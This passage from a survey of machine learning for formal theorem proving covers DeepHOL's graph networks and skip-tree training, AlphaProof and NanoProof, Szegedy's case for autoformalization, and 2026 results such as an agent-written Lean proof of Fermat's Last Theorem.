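Google released HOList's code and data, and other researchers soon built on them. In *AI and theorem proving continued*, a discussion thread for Lean users, Rute (2020) announced a guide to HOList's interface for people who wanted to connect it to another proof assistant. Rute also pointed to a University of Central Florida tutorial on replacing DeepHOL's networks with one's own.

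The full benchmark requires a lot of computing power, and earlier work had used 2,000 processors. Lamont and colleagues trained their networks on HOList's data but could therefore test them in the prover only on a small scale. As a result, most of their HOList results are prediction accuracies, the kind of score that HOList was meant to replace.

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of learning without human proofs to HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. They criticized DeepHOL for its hand-designed premise scores and fixed search order. Their system learns which goals to work on and when to return to an earlier alternative. It can also supply terms, but only variables that already occur in the goal.

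TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems, while three hammers together proved 112. It proved at most 116 when breadth-first search replaced its learned search, which suggests that DeepHOL's simple search also made it miss some proofs. TacticZero trained for two weeks on one graphics chip. Its test included only theorems known to be provable with its tactics, so its success rate is not comparable with DeepHOL's.

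### Provers trained on checked proofs in 2025 and 2026

The loop of attempting theorems, checking the proofs and training on them is now common. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses it in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A network suggests tactics and estimates how difficult each goal is, and the estimates guide a tree search.

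AlphaProof's network receives the hypotheses along with the goal, and it writes each tactic as text, so it can introduce new terms. In one example, a tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the main idea in a well-known proof that there are infinitely many primes. DeepHOL had no tactic for such a step.

AlphaProof also had much more material to practice on than DeepHOL, whose loops used about 10,000 theorems. A language model translated roughly one million problems into 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many translations are inaccurate, but AlphaProof can still learn from a false statement because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Its main training took about 80,000 days of computing time on Google's AI chips.

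When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, after two to three days of computing for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medalist's score.

However, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300,000 steps from human Lean proofs before the loop began. Kripner and Straka (2026) also start with human proofs in *NanoProof*, and explain that writing valid and varied tactics is itself hard. DeepHOL could do without training on human proofs partly because it chose from a list of 41 tactics, so even a random choice was a real tactic.

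NanoProof is an open system modeled on AlphaProof, and two of its techniques closely resemble DeepHOL's. It prunes its proofs before training on them, although it removes whole tactics instead of premises. In one run, this shortened 59% of multi-step proofs. It also rejects any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal, which ruled out 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

Small groups can now afford this kind of research. NanoProof's loop ran for 45 hours on eight GPUs and two ordinary computing nodes. The system then solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, which come mostly from competitions, with 16 attempts at each. AlphaProof, which used more than 10,000 times as much computation in total, solved 96.3% with two minutes of search per problem.

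Many of the strongest recent provers are large language models that write long stretches of proof, or whole proofs, and use Lean to check them. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether a small network with a good search could compete with such models using the same amount of computation.

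## Graph networks, skip-tree training and the turn to autoformalization

The first version of DeepHOL, the group's prover for HOL Light, received each formula as a string of brackets and names. A function could be hundreds of tokens away from its argument, and repeated occurrences of a variable were not marked as the same object. In May 2019, Paliwal and colleagues represented the formulas as graphs instead. A year later, the group trained a language model to complete formulas, and Szegedy argued that machines should learn to read ordinary mathematics.

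### Formulas as graphs

A graph begins as a syntax tree, in which each node links to its parts. The tree for the statement "for all x, x = x" has 27 nodes, about half of which describe types. The variable x occurs three times, once after "for all" and twice in the equation. Paliwal and colleagues merged all identical subexpressions, so x becomes one node with three parents. Merging the repeated types as well reduces the graph to 15 nodes.

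Each node starts with a learned list of 128 numbers for its symbol, and the network updates these lists in rounds. In each round, a small network computes a message for every link from the lists at both ends. A node averages the messages from its parents and, separately, those from its children. It then changes its own list:

new h = h + F(h, p, c)

Here h is the node's old list, p and c are the two averages, and F is another small network. After 12 rounds, a node's list can contain information from nodes up to 12 links away. To get an embedding of the whole formula, the network expands each list to 1,024 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all nodes.

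Earlier networks for syntax trees sent information only upward, from the parts to the whole, so x + 1 had the same embedding wherever it occurred. In the new network, the embedding of x + 1 also depends on the rest of the formula.

### Where the improvement came from

The graph network learned only from human proofs. The rest of DeepHOL stayed much the same.

| Network | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
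| Best earlier imitation network, formulas as strings | 32.65% |
| Bag of words | 37.98% |
| Graph, no messages | 40.86% |
| Graph, 12 rounds of messages | 49.95% |
| Same, variable names hidden | 37.36% |
| Same, messages only from parents | 48.40% |
| Same, messages only from children | 40.99% |
| Same, identical subexpressions not merged | 45.67% |

The best network also beat the group's earlier reinforcement learning loop, which had reached 38.9%. But only about half of its gain over the earlier imitation network came from message passing. The bag-of-words model, which ignores how the symbols in a formula are arranged, also did better than the earlier network, which received the whole string, so the older design evidently made poor use of a formula's structure.

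The results also allow a rough estimate of chance variation. Without messages, the links between nodes have no effect, so all the graph variants that keep variable names should perform about equally well, and they proved between 39.72% and 41.76% of the theorems. Differences of one or two percentage points may therefore be due to chance, including the one between 49.95% with all messages and 48.40% with messages only from parents.

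Passing each node messages only from its children gave no clear improvement over passing no messages, so nearly all the benefit came from giving each subexpression information about its surroundings. The contents of a subexpression can still matter, because the final embedding draws on every node.

Hiding the variable names hurt performance more than removing the messages did. The names carry no logical information, and different variables still had different nodes, so the network must have relied on the habits of the library's authors, who tend to use the same letters for the same purposes. It might do worse on mathematics written by people with other habits.

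The proofs it found averaged 1.93 steps, but one step can replace many lines of a human proof. In a conference talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, Szegedy (2020) showed a topology theorem whose human proof takes more than 20 lines. DeepHOL proved it with one call to MESON, HOL Light's first-order search tactic, and five well-chosen premises. Szegedy labeled the example cherry-picked. It shows that the network could find the right premises, but an average below two steps gives little evidence that it could plan a long argument.

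### Rewriting without formulas

Lee and colleagues tested how much reasoning a program can do with embeddings alone. They trained one graph network to predict whether a premise can rewrite a theorem and another to predict the embedding of the result. The system could chain several rewrites by feeding each predicted embedding into the next prediction, without computing the formulas in between. The group carried out the same rewrites in HOL Light and checked whether the predicted embedding still indicated which premises could rewrite the final formula. After four steps the predictions were much worse than after one, but still much better than predictions from the embedding of a random formula. This baseline accounts for the fact that a few premises can rewrite many formulas, so a network can beat chance just by favoring them. The networks had trained only on single rewrites of library theorems,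 which made the test harder. The group did not use the method to find proofs. *Multi-Operational Mathematical Derivations in Latent Space* (2023) later extended the idea from rewriting to several mathematical operations.

### Skip-tree training

All these networks needed proofs or the results of proof steps as training data. Rabe and colleagues wanted a task that needed only formulas, much as language models learn from plain text by predicting missing words. In skip-tree training, a program removes a complete subexpression from a formula and the network has to restore it.

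Take the theorem x = y ⇒ a + x = a + y, where the arrow means "implies". If the program removes the assumption, the network receives

? ⇒ a + x = a + y

and should answer x = y. Other answers also make the statement true, such as y = x, or "x = 0 and y = 0". The test accepts only the original, so the network has to choose a general condition over a special one and even follow the habit of writing x before y.

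The program also hides two other subexpressions that the network does not have to restore, which makes the task harder and the input shorter. The group made roughly 26 million examples from about 360,000 statements in the training proofs. The network was a small six-layer Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

For comparison, the group trained the same network to restore arbitrary runs of tokens, which can start or end in the middle of a subexpression. The table gives the share of exact matches on theorems held out of training, with eight attempts per question for each network. The skip-tree results are for the uniform variant, in which every subexpression is equally likely to be removed.

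| Missing part | Skip-tree | Best result with arbitrary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Type of a variable or constant | 96.21% | 77.25% |
| Assumption of a theorem | 40.85% | 3.32% |
| One side of an equation | 46.57% | 3.55% |

An ordinary algorithm can often work out a missing type, so the other two tasks are better tests of mathematical ability. Some of the network's wrong answers were close. For natural numbers, xⁿ = 1 exactly when "x = 1 or n = 0". Two of the network's attempts were "x = 1 or n = 1" and "x = 0 or n = 1", which have the right form but the wrong numbers.

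The gap in scores between the two methods overstates the difference in what the networks had learned. Networks trained on arbitrary runs of tokens had never learned where a subexpression ends, so they often added extra tokens or stopped too early, and few of their answers were even valid expressions. Under an exact-match test, an answer counts as wrong even if its only error is the last bracket.

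### Machine-made conjectures

A completion that differs from the original may still be true, and perhaps new, so Rabe and colleagues gave the completed statements to DeepHOL to prove. On the assumptions task, 26.20% of the completions were provable and appeared neither as the original theorem nor in the training data, compared with 12.28% on the equations task. Both figures are lower bounds, since this version of DeepHOL could prove only about 58% of the human-written validation theorems.

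Truth is a weak standard because a network can meet it with trivial statements, such as an equation with identical sides or a theorem that assumes "false", from which anything follows. The group found several such cases. To test for usefulness, they added the provable statements to the library, ran DeepHOL's reinforcement learning loop and counted how many of the additions served as premises in its pruned proofs.

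DeepHOL used 3,445 of the 3,857 statements added from the assumptions task at least once, and 979 of the 3,440 equations. It did not necessarily need these statements, since it might have found other proofs without them. Some of the most frequently used statements were known theorems with different variable names.

Others did fill gaps in the library. DeepHOL used one of them, that b = a + c implies a = b − c for vectors, 1,728 times. People had proved it repeatedly inside longer proofs but had never added it to the library as a theorem. Another, that the terms of any sequence form a countable set, had no equivalent in the library or in any human proof, and DeepHOL used it 15 times.

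### Szegedy's case for autoformalization

The group's networks could learn only from formal libraries, which contain a tiny part of mathematics. In his 2020 paper, Szegedy proposed autoformalization as a way to use the rest and as a path to general AI.

A July 2019 draft by Szegedy gives the argument in detail. Anything that people can specify precisely, such as a computer program or a physical model, is open to mathematical reasoning. A system that can learn any area of mathematics should therefore be able to learn any science, once someone has formalized it. The argument does not cover the large part of practical reasoning that concerns things nobody knows how to state precisely.

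Szegedy doubted that self-play, the obvious alternative to reading, would work for mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In a game, the opponent supplies problems of suitable difficulty, and nearly every game ends with a winner to learn from. A mathematical system has to choose what to investigate, and no one has a good definition of an interesting theorem. It might also develop concepts that people could not understand, which would leave them unable to evaluate or use the system. Human mathematics offers a large collection of problems that people already consider worthwhile.

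The conjecture experiment supports part of this. Generating provable statements was fairly easy, but restatements of known theorems also scored well on the group's measure of usefulness.

Szegedy expected a direct translator from text to formulas to be brittle and unlikely to work. Mathematical texts leave assumptions unstated or put them many pages away, and a system that trains on its own mistranslations may get steadily worse. The draft proposes a less direct method:

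1. A network takes an image of a page and predicts the embedding of the formal statement, without writing the statement itself.
2. A prover derives new theorems from known ones, and another network steers it toward the predicted embedding.
3. If a derived theorem comes close enough and is not trivial, the system accepts it as the translation and trains on the pair.

Szegedy's autoformalization plan resembles the experiment of Lee and colleagues, which also used embeddings in place of formulas. The system could still mistranslate a statement into one that was provable, and Szegedy called filtering candidates one of the weakest points of the plan.

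The draft predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. The more cautious published forecast, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, was that autoformalization could make a human-level mathematical reasoning engine possible in that time. The newsletter objects that there may be no single human level. The objection is fair, because mathematicians differ widely in ability and specialty, and the forecast includes no test for whether a machine has reached human level.

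### Direct translation with language models

Direct translation worked much sooner than the draft suggested. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues, including Szegedy and Rabe, gave general language models a few examples of translated problems and asked them to translate others for the proof assistant Isabelle.

One problem asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, correctly rephrased this as a formal theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes "false". This is surprising because Isabelle's largest proof archive amounted to less than 0.18% of Codex's training data, and almost no existing text paired ordinary mathematics with Isabelle code.

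Of 150 competition problems that the researchers checked by hand, Codex translated 38 perfectly, or 25.3%. The most common fault, in 46 translations, was failing to connect an ordinary concept with its formal definition. For "linear function", for example, Codex used an Isabelle term that does not exist. It translated the same problem correctly when given a related example that explained the concept of a line.

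The team trained its neural prover on the translated problems in a reinforcement learning loop, and the prover's success rate on MiniF2F rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, even though the translator was usually wrong. Inaccurate translations were also useful later for training AlphaProof. Accuracy matters much more when people want to know whether a particular published theorem is correct.

Wu and colleagues cite Szegedy's idea of a feedback loop between learning and formal systems. Szegedy later moved to Morph Labs and continued to argue for the approach. In the TWIML AI interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he presents it as a route to safer AI and a source of checked training data.

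### Autoformalization in 2026

According to slides from the Topos Institute in February 2026, even the impressive results of 2025 had depended on people to check or correct translations and to spell out proofs. Systems have since taken over more of this work. In May, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presented AutoformBot, which coordinates thousands of language-model agents to turn textbooks into a Lean library.

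In September, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2). Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Claude followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the mathematics was not new. A researcher occasionally told it what to work on next. Kevin Buzzard holds a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. In his view, reported in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

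Coordination was a major obstacle. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used the tree to decide what to prove next. Each statement also had a plain-language description so that agents could find and reuse what others had proved.

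The final theorem is unlikely to be mistranslated, because its statement is short and a program confirmed that it matches the version already in Mathlib. Lean checked the intermediate steps, so a badly chosen definition there could not make the final result false, but it could mislead someone who wanted to reuse that part of the proof. Buzzard told Anthropic that such machine-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on.

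The method differs from the one Szegedy outlined in 2019. The agents wrote formal statements directly, without first predicting embeddings. They also worked in Lean, whereas the 2019 draft had favored HOL Light and its relatives, partly because Lean did not yet have a large library.

The run was expensive, producing about six billion output tokens, but individuals can take on smaller projects. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

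Anthropic also reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can check its ideas on partial formal proofs as it goes. Szegedy had predicted that reasoning and formalization would improve each other in this way. Anthropic's claim so far rests on its impression, without a measurement of how much the formal work helps.
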